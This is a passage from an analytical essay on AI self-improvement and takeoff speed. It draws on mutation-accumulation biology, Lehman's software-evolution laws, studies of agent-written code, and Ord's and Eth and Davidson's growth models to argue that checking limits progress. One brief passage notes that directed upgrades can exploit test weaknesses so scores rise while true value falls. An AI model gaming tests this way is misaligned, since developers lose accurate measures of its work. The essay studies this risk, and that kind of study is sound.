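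However, a virus can die from too many mutations without crossing Eigen's threshold. Suppose each of the 13 extra mutations has a 36% chance of being lethal. If the number of mutations varies randomly around that average, only e^(−0.36 × 13), or about 0.9%, of the genomes survive. This smooth decline accounts for a 99% fall without any competition between fitter and sturdier types. Bull and colleagues argue that such experiments show extinction, which happens when even the best type leaves less than one surviving descendant on average. They wrote in 2005 that no experiment had yet demonstrated an error threshold.

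Later papers disagree about this. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* agrees with Bull and colleagues, while *Viral quasispecies* considers a version of the error threshold the likely explanation. Besides causing mutations, ribavirin affects the immune response and an enzyme in the host's cells, according to *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity*, which describes how the drug works as still largely unclear. The poliovirus results are good evidence that a rise in errors can be fatal, but they only weakly support a sharp threshold.

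### Muller's ratchet and the drift barrier

Even below the error threshold, a population can lose its best members by chance. Muller pointed out that in a population without sexual reproduction, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may happen to leave no offspring. A new mutation is very unlikely to reverse an old one exactly, so the lost group is unlikely to return. The next-best group becomes the best, and it can later be lost the same way. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after a wheel that turns in only one direction.

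In the simplest model, a share e^(−*U*/*s*) of the population has no harmful mutations. For a microbe with *U* = 0.0001 and *s* = 0.001, that share is about 90%, so this group is unlikely to die out by chance. If *U* were 0.01, the share would be 0.0045%, or 45 individuals in a population of a million, and they could all die out by chance. Sexual reproduction can reverse the loss by combining undamaged genes from two parents.

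Mildly harmful mutations can also persist by chance. Selection can't reliably remove a mutation if the harm it does is smaller than about one divided by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. For an effective population of 10,000, that means harm below 0.01%. The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed in 2010 that this creates a "drift barrier". As a trait nears perfection, the remaining improvements become smaller, until chance outweighs selection and the trait stops improving.

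The noise floor creates a similar barrier in AI development, because a developer can't reliably reject a harmful change whose effect is smaller than the noise. This barrier is harder to lower than the one in evolution, because detecting a regression half as large takes four times as many training runs, while selection can act on mutations half as harmful if the population doubles.

Harmful changes below the barrier don't necessarily stop progress. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* describes simulations of human populations with 2 to 10 new harmful mutations per person. Many slightly harmful mutations spread through the whole population, but fewer beneficial ones with larger effects made up for them. The harmful mutations still slowed adaptation to a changing environment by 13% to 55%. Similarly, if a developer adopted ten upgrades that each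 added one point and thirty changes that each removed 0.1 points without being detected, the system would gain seven points instead of ten, so progress would be 30% slower.

### Applying the biology to AI

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) compares bugs in self-improving software to accumulating mutations. Bugs that do no obvious harm are very hard to detect, and they may build on one another over many generations until the system makes mistakes or breaks down completely.

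| Biology | AI development |
|---|---|
| Length of the sequence | Number of abilities that tests have to protect |
| Error rate per site | Chance that an upgrade damages a given ability and the check misses it |
| Natural selection | Testing, including faults that users find later |
| Harmless mutation | Change that affects no ability anyone needs |
| Chance in a finite population | Noise in test scores |

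The earlier limit on missed failures has the same form as Eigen's. If a system has *N* abilities and each upgrade has a small chance *u* of damaging any one of them unnoticed, the rate of missed failures is about *N* × *u*. With gains of 5% and losses of 30%, growth therefore requires

*N* < ln 1.05 / (0.357 × *u*)

If *u* is one in 10,000, the limit is about 1,370 abilities. For a system with ten times as many abilities, the checks would have to miss only a tenth as many regressions per ability.

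This result assumes that damage to any one ability reduces the whole system's capability by 30%. If each ability contributed an equal share, losing one of 1,370 would reduce it by only 0.07%. The number of abilities would then cancel out, and growth would continue as long as *u* stayed below a limit slightly under 5%. So the error threshold is a serious concern for AI only if small faults can disable large parts of the system. A bug in the code that every training run uses might do that, but losing skill at chess probably wouldn't.

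Yampolskiy also mentions the more worrying possibility that accumulated errors could make a system worse at judging its successors. Suppose the check at first misses a fault in 2% of upgrades, and each missed fault raises that rate by a tenth of its current value. With gains of 5% and losses of 30%, growth would reverse after about 475 upgrades on average, when capability was several million times its starting level. With gains of 1%, it would reverse after only about 175, when capability was about a third above its starting level. This feedback therefore matters much more once a system has used up its large improvements.

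### Where the analogy breaks down

A computer can copy an AI system exactly, so running a million copies introduces no new errors. Faults enter only when somebody changes the system, so a developer who can't find a worthwhile upgrade can stop without the system deteriorating. In biology, by contrast, every generation brings new mutations even if the organism is already well adapted.

Upgrades are also directed, unlike mutations, which happen without regard to their effects. A person or an AI system proposes an upgrade for a reason and can avoid parts of the system that seem fragile. This should make harmful changes less common, though the audits and the LM2LM study show that directed changes still do harm quite often. Directed search can also exploit weaknesses in a test, which makes the missed errors less random than mutations. Scores can then rise over a chain of upgrades while the true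 value of the upgrades falls.

The most important difference is that developers can restore old versions. A population that has lost its best genes can't get them back, but a company can keep every earlier model and copy of its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much better with its archive of old versions than without it, although some of that improvement may have come from the extra starting points the archive provided.

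Restoring an old version helps most when the developer finds the fault quickly. If each upgrade raises capability by 5% and a fault lowers it by 30%, going back seven upgrades to the version before the fault would raise capability slightly. Going back eight would lower it, because the lost gains would outweigh the repair. The developer would do better to remove the faulty change and keep the later ones, much as sexual reproduction separates good genes from bad ones. Doing this is easy if the changes are independent, but it gets harder as the system becomes more complex and later changes depend on earlier ones.

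Muller's ratchet applies to AI only in a weak form. It operates only if nobody notices faults until too much depends on them, or if developers have thrown away what they would need to undo the damage. The drift barrier is a closer analogy, because keeping an old version doesn't help a developer who can't tell that it was better.

### Agents that choose worse successors

The biological models leave out any decision about which changes to make. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that makes such decisions imperfectly. At each step, the agent takes an action and chooses the policy, or set of rules for acting, for the next step. It can earn between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, and it values a unit one step later at γ units now, where γ is below 1. Its expected total discounted utility is therefore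 at most 1 / (1 − γ).

Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that self-modification does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges the consequences by its current goals. Tětek and colleagues allow a small mistake. At the start, the agent's plan is worth at most ε less than the best possible plan, counting all future utility at its discounted value. They prove that at step *t* the expected loss, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

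the smaller of ε / γ^(*t*−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

The agent gives little weight to distant losses. At the start, it counts a loss of δ units at step *t* as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. Choosing a successor that will eventually perform terribly can therefore be a tiny mistake by the agent's own measure.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, so the agent can earn up to 100 units and its initial plan is almost perfect. The possible loss reaches about 1.5 units by step 501 and all 100 by about step 917. Making the initial mistake ten times smaller delays total failure by only 229 steps. If γ is 0.9, the agent cares less about the future, and total failure can come by about step 67.

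In this model, mistakes in choosing upgrades are more dangerous than slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discounting. An agent with those flaws that always chooses the best option according to its own knowledge can lose no more with self-modification than without it. It never chooses a successor that looks worse to it, so its errors don't grow.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues point out that agents needn't perform this badly. The researchers assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step and that nobody outside can correct it. Their model strictly limits the size of a mistake but doesn't make large mistakes rarer than small ones, as a realistic model might. It also measures only lost utility, so it doesn't distinguish a successor that is less competent from one that has different goals.

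AI companies can interrupt the process in ways that the model excludes. If a developer tested each new version over a long enough period and rejected any that fell more than ε short of the best available performance, the loss could not grow beyond ε. That test would be hard to apply, because nobody knows what the best available performance is. It is more practical to compare each new version with several old ones on long tasks, which can reveal a gradual decline that comparisons with only the previous version would miss. The exponential loss remains a risk for a developer who judges upgrades mainly by their immediate results.

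## Why a system that keeps changing gets harder to change

Even a faultless upgrade can make the next one harder, because later changes have to fit with it. Suppose a company adds a special rule to its billing program for each large customer. Every rule works, but after a few years a programmer who wants to change one price has to read hundreds of rules first. In the formula (*b* + *c*) / (*p* × *g*), this complexity increases the time to build a candidate (*b*) and the time to check it (*c*), and may lower the share of candidates that work (*p*).

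### Lehman's laws

In the late 1960s IBM asked one of its researchers, Meir Lehman, to study how the company wrote software. IBM's programmers had begun to measure their productivity in lines of code and passed tests, and it was rising by those measures (Godfrey, 2013). Lehman went on to study the development of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. IBM made no use of the study, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), but in 1974 Lehman drew three "laws of software evolution" from this single system. By the time of *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (Lehman, 1996) there were eight. The dates below come from *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001).

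| Law | Year | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | 1974 | A program in use has to keep adapting, or it becomes less and less satisfactory |
| 2. Increasing complexity | 1974 | Complexity rises as a program changes, unless somebody works to reduce it |
| 3. Self-regulation | 1974 | Feedback keeps a program's growth close to a steady trend |
| 4. Organizational stability | 1978 | The rate of useful work on a program stays about constant over its life |
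| 5. Familiarity | 1978 | People have to keep up with what the program does, which limits how much each release can add |
| 6. Continuing growth | 1991 | A program has to keep gaining functions to satisfy its users |
| 7. Declining quality | 1996 | Quality appears to fall unless developers adapt the program to changes around it |
| 8. Feedback system | 1996 | Development contains many feedback loops, and improving it means taking them into account |

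Lehman's laws cover only what he called E-type programs, which do a job in the real world, such as handling a bank's payments. An S-type program only has to meet a fixed mathematical specification, so it is finished once it is correct. A kernel that must return the same numbers as a slower one is close to S-type, while an AI system that works for customers is E-type.

Lehman explained the second law by pointing out that each change adds connections between parts of a program, in no planned pattern. Further additions get harder if developers ignore the tangle, but tidying it up leaves less time to make them. Lehman concluded that, with limited resources, growth slows either way.

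The seventh law is about the assumptions every program makes about its users and surroundings. Nobody wrote many of them down, and some become false as the world changes. A coding agent trained on last year's version of a programming tool may write commands that no longer work. So an AI developer that stops making upgrades will add no new faults, but its system will still become less useful.

### Turski's growth model

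Władysław Turski, a computer scientist at Warsaw University, proposed an equation for how such a program grows. If *s*ᵢ is the number of modules (separate pieces of code) in release *i*, and *E* is a constant, then

*s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₋₁ + *E* / *s*ᵢ₋₁²

In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (1997), Lehman, Ramil and colleagues interpret *E* as the constant effort in the fourth law and the inverse square as the effect of growing complexity. One way to get a square is to count the pairs of modules in a program, since *s* modules form *s*(*s* − 1)/2 pairs, or about *s*²/2 when *s* is large. If the work of adding a module is proportional to the number of pairs it might disrupt, a fixed amount of effort adds a number of modules proportional to 1/*s*².

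When each release adds only a little, the equation is close to

d*s*/d*t* = *E* / *s*²

where *t* counts releases. Turski (2002), in *The reference model for smooth growth of software systems revisited*, made the same move to a differential equation. Multiplying both sides by *s*² and integrating from a starting size *s*₀ gives

*s* = (*s*₀³ + 3*Et*)^(1/3)

Once the program is many times its original size, *s*₀, that starting size hardly matters, and the program's size grows as the cube root of time. Suppose a program has 1,000 modules and its next release adds 100. At 2,000 modules a release adds 25, and at 4,000 it adds about six. By the formula, the first doubling takes about 23 releases and the second about 187.

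If capability grew like this, *r* in the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ would be −2, and progress would become very slow. But a program's size is a poor measure of its capability. The model also assumes constant effort, whereas a self-improving AI supplies more effort as it improves. If effort grew with the cube of size, size would grow exponentially despite the inverse-square penalty.

Lehman and colleagues tested Turski's model on 21 releases of Logica's financial transaction system, which grew from 977 to 2,699 modules. When they fitted the model to only the first six releases, its error averaged about 75 modules across all 21. That is a good forecast, but a straight line fitted to all 21 releases did about as well as Turski's curve. They preferred the curve partly because no system can grow forever, though Turski's cube-root curve has no upper limit either.

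### Linux and the later tests

Linux grew faster and faster in the 1990s, which contradicted Turski's model. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, released between 1994 and 2000. They had expected growth to slow, because hundreds of people were contributing code with little central planning. Instead, the number of lines of code in the development versions, leaving out comments and blank lines, closely followed

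lines = 0.21*d*² + 252*d* + 90,055

where *d* is the number of days since version 1.0. By this formula, Linux gained about 250 lines a day at first and about 1,090 a day after 2,000 days.

Linux may have escaped the slowdown because most of its new code had little to do with the rest. Drivers, which let the system work with particular devices, came to make up more than 60% of the code, and they are largely independent of one another. Somebody adding support for a new network card doesn't need to understand the sound system. Godfrey and Tu also measured total growth rather than growth per developer, so an increase in contributors could have hidden that each change was getting harder.

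Herraiz and colleagues reviewed nine studies of the laws in open-source software. All nine supported continuing change and continuing growth. Eight at least partly rejected increasing complexity, and the ninth, a qualitative review of eight projects, supported it. The largest study covered 8,621 projects, about 40% of which grew at an accelerating rate. The accelerating projects were usually large and had many participants, while many of the others were one-person projects that might have been abandoned.

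These results count strongly against a universal slowdown, but they are weaker evidence about complexity itself. Most of the studies measured size over time and inferred complexity from whether growth slowed. A 2010 study of Linux did measure complexity, and found that the average per function was falling because developers kept adding small, simple functions. That average is weak evidence of whether the difficult functions became easier to change. The same study found that Linux's growth had become linear, which is still much faster than cube-root growth.

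The evidence for the laws is also limited. Lehman admitted that the early studies had at most about twenty data points. However, Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis which found that commercial versions of Unix slowed down as the laws predict, while research and academic versions did not. The thesis attributed the difference to commercial pressure, which AI companies also face.

### Entangled machine learning code

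Machine learning makes it harder to keep parts as separate as Linux drivers. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), where "technical debt" means the extra work that quick solutions cause later. They summed up one problem as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement, using their location, the time of day and their past purchases. If an engineer changes how the system records location, retraining can change the weight the model gives to all three.

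Corrections can make this worse. Suppose a second team finds that the model's predictions are too high for tourists, and trains a small model to adjust them. If the first team later fixes the original fault, the adjustment makes the predictions too low. Each team's work improved the system at the time, but now neither team can safely change its model alone. Sculley and colleagues warned that chains of such corrections can bring improvement to a halt.

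The argument about entanglement drew on experience with systems at Google before today's language models, and it did not measure how much development slowed. But entanglement clearly makes checking harder. If ten upgrades are independent, a developer can check each one separately. If any two may interfere, the developer has 45 pairs to consider, and if larger groups may interfere too, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Testing only the complete system avoids most of this work, but if the score falls, the developer still has to find which upgrade caused it.

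### How well AI agents maintain code

Maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of the lifetime cost of software, according to research cited in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If AI agents write most of an AI company's code, the speed of later work depends partly on how easy that code is to change.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written code with human code by having agents build on both. They deleted the bodies of some functions in real software projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then tried the same follow-up task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the original human ones.

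The agents solved fewer follow-up tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the share solved fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Across all the models, the outcome differed between the two versions 454 times, and in 64.3% of these cases the agent succeeded on the human version. Each comparison used a single attempt, so many of the individual differences must be due to luck, but luck alone would have produced a split close to 50%.

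Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the gap. The best clues were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. This makes the problem hard to check for, because the rewritten code had already passed its tests. To catch it, a developer would have had to test how well another agent could extend the code, which takes far longer than running the existing tests.

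The harm could also build up over many changes. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent sees only the new requirements and its own earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then adds two more languages, more complex searches, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version around Python alone has to redo much of it later.

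To measure how far complexity had collected in a few places, the team gave each function *f* a weight of

*C*(*f*) × √*L*(*f*)

where *C* is the number of independent paths through the function and *L* is its number of lines. "Erosion" is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. It rose in 77% of runs. The average cost of a stage grew 2.2-fold from start to finish, and the share of solutions that passed the tests of core functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Some of this would have happened with perfect code, because the later stages involved larger programs and possibly harder requirements. But the agents' code was also twice as eroded as the code in 473 human projects, which degraded less often and by smaller amounts.

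Asking the agents for cleaner code gave them a better start but did not slow the decline. It also raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average and lowered the share of correct solutions by 2.3 percentage points.

There are signs that better models will cope better. *SWE-CI* gave agents 100 tasks based on the histories of real projects, each covering an average of 233 days of human development and allowing up to 20 rounds of changes. Most of the 20 models tested broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks, but two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half. Each company's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones. In their successful solutions, most models followed formatting rules better than people did, but all 20 scored worse than people on an index of how easy code is to maintain.

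*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an older study of ordinary use, estimated how open-source projects changed after they adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Code complexity rose by 41.6% on average and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30.3%, and both increases lasted. Lehman's second law would predict this pattern, though the study covered early tools, and the novelty may also have worn off for developers.

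### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that understanding gets harder as it advances. They called this the "complexity brake". In the passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that deeper study of natural systems usually demands more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They used the idea to argue that AI would not reach human level by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, sets out the argument roughly like this:

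1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster computers.
2. That software has to come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science is only beginning to understand thought, and the complexity brake will slow it down.
4. Copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave.
5. The complexity brake applies to building AI from scratch too, and progress there has not been reliably exponential.

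AI Impacts objected that the argument provides no comparable measures of progress, so nobody can tell from it whether a brake would stop AI before or after 2045. Cannon replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning, but language models support the point better, because their developers trained them without a detailed theory of human thought and still can't fully explain how they work.

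The fifth step is therefore the weakest today, at least if the slowdown is supposed to come from the need to understand the system. A narrower version is still defensible, in which each further improvement requires more knowledge of the existing system. This version resembles Lehman's second law, and both are weak as forecasts because they leave open how fast the difficulty grows compared with the researchers' ability.

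### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, used the complexity brake in March 2026 to argue against a fast takeoff. Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself, but expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. He challenges three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models can keep producing better models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs.

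Lambert doubts that improvements will keep getting bigger, because the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the later stages of training, which make a model useful) lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. Automated methods for designing neural networks attracted similar excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed how Lambert worked.

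Efficiency suffers when people have to direct many agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents and still find work for 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. People also remain part of the loop, because leaders have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing. Lambert calls this friction minor but permanent.

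All of these frictions are plausible, but progress would be linear only if the losses grew just fast enough to cancel everything that better models add. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, linear progress means that *r* is 0, so a more capable AI does not speed up progress at all. Lambert gives examples of losses but doesn't estimate how fast they grow. Lambert also says that better infrastructure permanently raises the rate of experiments, which by itself would make progress faster than before. Slower exponential growth would fit most of Lambert's examples equally well.

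### Rebuilding, cleaning up and simplifying

Developers can escape from complexity by starting again. The 1974 version of Lehman's first law said that a system keeps changing until replacing it becomes more economical. Suppose the first change to a program takes one day and each change makes the next take 1% longer. Three hundred changes then take about 1,880 days. If the developer rebuilds the program after every hundred changes, and each rebuild takes 50 days, the same 300 changes take about 610 days including two rebuilds. Rebuilding keeps the average time per change roughly constant instead of letting it rise, which lowers *k* but doesn't change *r*. This works only if rebuilds don't take longer each time, which they might, because a new version usually has to do everything the old one did.

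AI companies already rebuild the most important part of their product when they train a new model from scratch. The new model's weights, or parameters, don't contain the patches that developers applied to the old model, but much of what surrounds the weights carries over.

| Part of an AI company's system | Rebuilt or accumulated? | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rebuilt for a major new model, accumulated when developers train an existing model further | Old faults, if training continues from old weights |
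| Model design and training method | Mostly kept, with a few changes at a time | Settings chosen to suit parts that have since changed |
| Training data | Accumulated, with some filtering | Old mistakes, including those in text by earlier models |
| Kernels | Often rewritten for new chips | Little, because each has a clear specification |
| Code for training and running models | Accumulated, with occasional rewrites | Special cases, workarounds and forgotten settings |
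| Tests and automatic graders | Accumulated | Tasks that no longer match what users need |
| Agents' instructions and notes | Easy to rewrite | Advice written for weaker models |

Even a model that starts with fresh weights may learn an old model's mistakes if the old model wrote some of its training examples or graded its answers. Outdated tests are a particular concern, because a company that keeps using them will reject some good upgrades and accept some bad ones.

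AI can do much of the clean-up. Lehman's argument that growth slows either way depends on limited resources, and a company can assign thousands of agents to tidy code that no person wants to touch. A clean-up is also one of the easier changes to check, because the program should behave exactly as before. It is harder to check where tests are incomplete, and an agent might remove an odd-looking rule that some customer depends on. When agents work on their own code, they may also be worst at clean-up. In the comparison by Patel and colleagues, building on agent-written code lowered success most in refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The share of refactoring tasks solved fell by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

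Sometimes a new design removes the complexity. The Transformer did away with the LSTM's step-by-step processing of text, and a single language model can now do jobs that once required separate programs for translation, summarization and answering questions. Such replacements are hard to predict and, like any new design, need full-scale testing. They also tend to simplify the model more than the systems around it. For example, a simpler model design would not have removed the debugging setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs.

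## How checking enters models of takeoff speed

Most models of takeoff speed don't include checking as a separate factor. They count it as part of research effort, or assume that each improvement goes into use as soon as someone thinks of it. Modeling checking explicitly can change the predicted growth from explosive to very slow, depending on whether checks get faster along with everything else.

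### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In their model, the outcome depends on how many times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research ever done doubles. They call this number *r*, but it differs from the exponent *r* in the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, so it is written here as *r*ₛ, for software.

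The two numbers are closely related. Let *S* be the effectiveness of AI software and *Q* the total research done so far, so that *S* = *Q*^*r*ₛ. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, research proceeds at a rate proportional to *S*. Choosing units so that d*Q*/d*t* = *S*, the chain rule gives

d*S*/d*t* = *r*ₛ × *S*^(2 − 1/*r*ₛ)

The exponent in the growth equation is therefore 2 − 1/*r*ₛ, which passes 1 exactly when *r*ₛ does.

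Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r*ₛ − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r*ₛ is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r*ₛ is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 81 days.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r*ₛ from earlier research, including 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, they guessed 1 to 4 for AI software. They then lowered the guess to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which a loop with fixed chips would lack. They put the chance of a software explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

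These estimates already include some checking, since the researchers they count spent part of their time on tests. If checking always takes the same share of the work, *r*ₛ stays the same, but a growing share would lower it. With an *r*ₛ of 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, and twice as much AI labor is available, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If extra checking raised the work by a further 20% with every doubling, the 1.78 would become 2.14. Each doubling would then take 7% longer than the last, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

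### Why growth in steps rarely becomes infinite

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous. In the equation, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a better system can't help until somebody has built it and put it into use. Ord therefore describes growth in steps:

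*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Here *A*ₙ is capability after *n* rounds of the loop, and *f* is the gain from one more round. Suppose each round adds the square of current capability. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in a finite time. The step-by-step version goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, so it grows extraordinarily fast but is still finite after every round.

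Capability can become infinite at a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. The generation times *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on must therefore add up to a finite total, and capability must also grow without limit from round to round. Generation times can shrink every round and still have an infinite total. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total is more than five years after 100 rounds and grows without limit. If it takes 1/*n*² years, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years.

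Bigger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In Ord's example, a loop whose times shrink as 1/*n* never reaches infinite capability in a finite time, even though every round multiplies its capability *A* by 2ᴬ. A loop whose times shrink as 1/*n*^1.01 does, even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability.

Two early models of computers getting faster meet the condition. Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, proposed the first in 1985. It is the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that speed doesn't have to double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If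 it is only *n* times as fast, the total has no limit. Ord points out that real chips have needed more and more labor and money, and that factories can't produce a new generation arbitrarily quickly.

Shorter training runs could have the same effect in software. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. The developer would have to use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training rather than improve the model, which would slow the improvement in each round.

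Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out. If generation time reaches a minimum and each generation still adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord suggests a path in which growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, then becomes fast and exponential, and finally levels off.

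Running many projects at once doesn't remove the limit. If every improvement takes at least a day to start helping with other work, then all of today's work is done by systems that existed yesterday, and today's progress is finite however many projects are under way. Ord models this as d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*(*t* − *T*)), where the rate of progress depends on what capability *A* was a time *T* earlier.

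A defender of the standard equation can reply that nobody expected infinite capability, and Ord agrees that such a model could still fit well over a huge range of capability before it failed. The practical question is how short the minimum generation time is, and checking is one factor that could determine it.

### A checking time that never shrinks

Suppose that designing an upgrade takes *D* days at human speed, that AI speeds this up by a factor of *s*, and that checking takes *C* days whatever the AI can do. Then

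cycle time = *D*/*s* + *C*

The table shows yearly growth when *D* is 60 days, each cycle adds 10% to capability, and the next cycle starts only after the check.

| Checking time | Design at human speed | Design 10 times as fast | Design takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.7-fold | 14-fold | 142-fold |
| 30 days | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 90 days | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |

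With a one-week check, at most 52 cycles fit into a year, so gains of 10% per cycle would multiply capability by at most about 142 (1.1⁵²). With a 90-day check, only about four cycles fit, and even an infinitely fast designer would barely improve on one ten times as fast as a person. Neither loop can reach infinite capability in a finite time, but the one with weekly checks could double its capability every 51 days. A one-day check would allow capability to grow about a quadrillion-fold in a year, but the loop would surely run out of 10% gains long before it grew that much.

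Long checks may come with larger gains, because a company that waits three months for a result can work on many changes in the meantime. The 90-day loop would match the weekly loop's 142-fold growth if each upgrade made the system 3.4 times as capable. That is a large gain for one upgrade, but a new generation of models combines many changes.

Growth can also speed up from year to year even if the checking time stays the same. Suppose each 90-day cycle brings twice the percentage gain of the one before, starting with 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Capability would grow about 3.3-fold in the first year and more than 1,000-fold in the second. A fixed checking time keeps capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is steadily exponential only if the gain per cycle stays about the same.

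### Checks that take longer as gains shrink

Real checks take longer when the gain is small, since halving a gain quadruples the computing power needed to confirm it. Better AI might also make tests faster, for example by making the software that runs them more efficient. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and tests speed up in proportion to capability. If *g* is the gain from an upgrade and *c* is a constant, the time to check it is

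*T* = *c* / (*g*² × *A*)

Leave out design time, and suppose first that every upgrade adds 10% and that the first check takes a week. Each check then takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. All the checks together take

7 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 7 × 11 = 77 days

This satisfies Ord's condition, so capability would become infinite within 77 days.

Now suppose that the *n*th upgrade adds a fraction 1/*n*, so the gains are 100%, 50%, 33% and so on. Starting from a capability of 1, the upgrades raise it to 2, then 3, then 4. Just before the *n*th upgrade, capability is *n*. The *n*th check therefore takes *c* × *n*² / *n* = *c* × *n*, which gets longer every time although the tests themselves are getting faster. The total time for *n* upgrades is

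*t* = *c* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

For large *n*, capability is close to √(2*t*/*c*), so it grows only as the square root of time. If the first check takes a day, capability reaches 10 times its starting level in 45 days, 100 times in about 14 years, and 1,000 times in nearly 1,400 years.

Most plausible cases lie between these two. Let the gain from each upgrade shrink in proportion to *A*^(−*a*), and let tests speed up in proportion to *A*ᵇ. One cycle adds *g* × *A* to capability and takes *c* / (*g*² × *A*ᵇ), so when gains are small, progress is approximately

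d*A*/d*t* = *g*³ × *A*^(1 + *b*) / *c*, which is proportional to *A*^(1 + *b* − 3*a*)

The exponent in the growth equation is therefore 1 + *b* − 3*a*, and growth is faster than exponential only if *b* is more than three times *a*. The 3 appears because halving the gain from each upgrade also quadruples the time needed to check it, so progress becomes eight times slower.

| How gains change | Tests never speed up (*b* = 0) | Tests speed up with capability (*b* = 1) |
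|---|---|---|
| They stay the same (*a* = 0) | Exponential | Infinite in a finite time |
| They halve when capability rises eightfold (*a* = 1/3) | Linear | Exponential |
| They halve when capability doubles (*a* = 1) | Cube root of time | Square root of time |

These calculations are illustrations, because the values of *a* and *b* don't come from data. They also assume that every upgrade works and that the developer tests one at a time. A developer could combine ten small changes and test them together, which would take far less computing power than testing them separately. But if most of the ten were harmful, the combination would fail and the developer would lose the good changes too. Combining changes therefore works best when most of them already succeed.

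### Whether thinking can replace experiments

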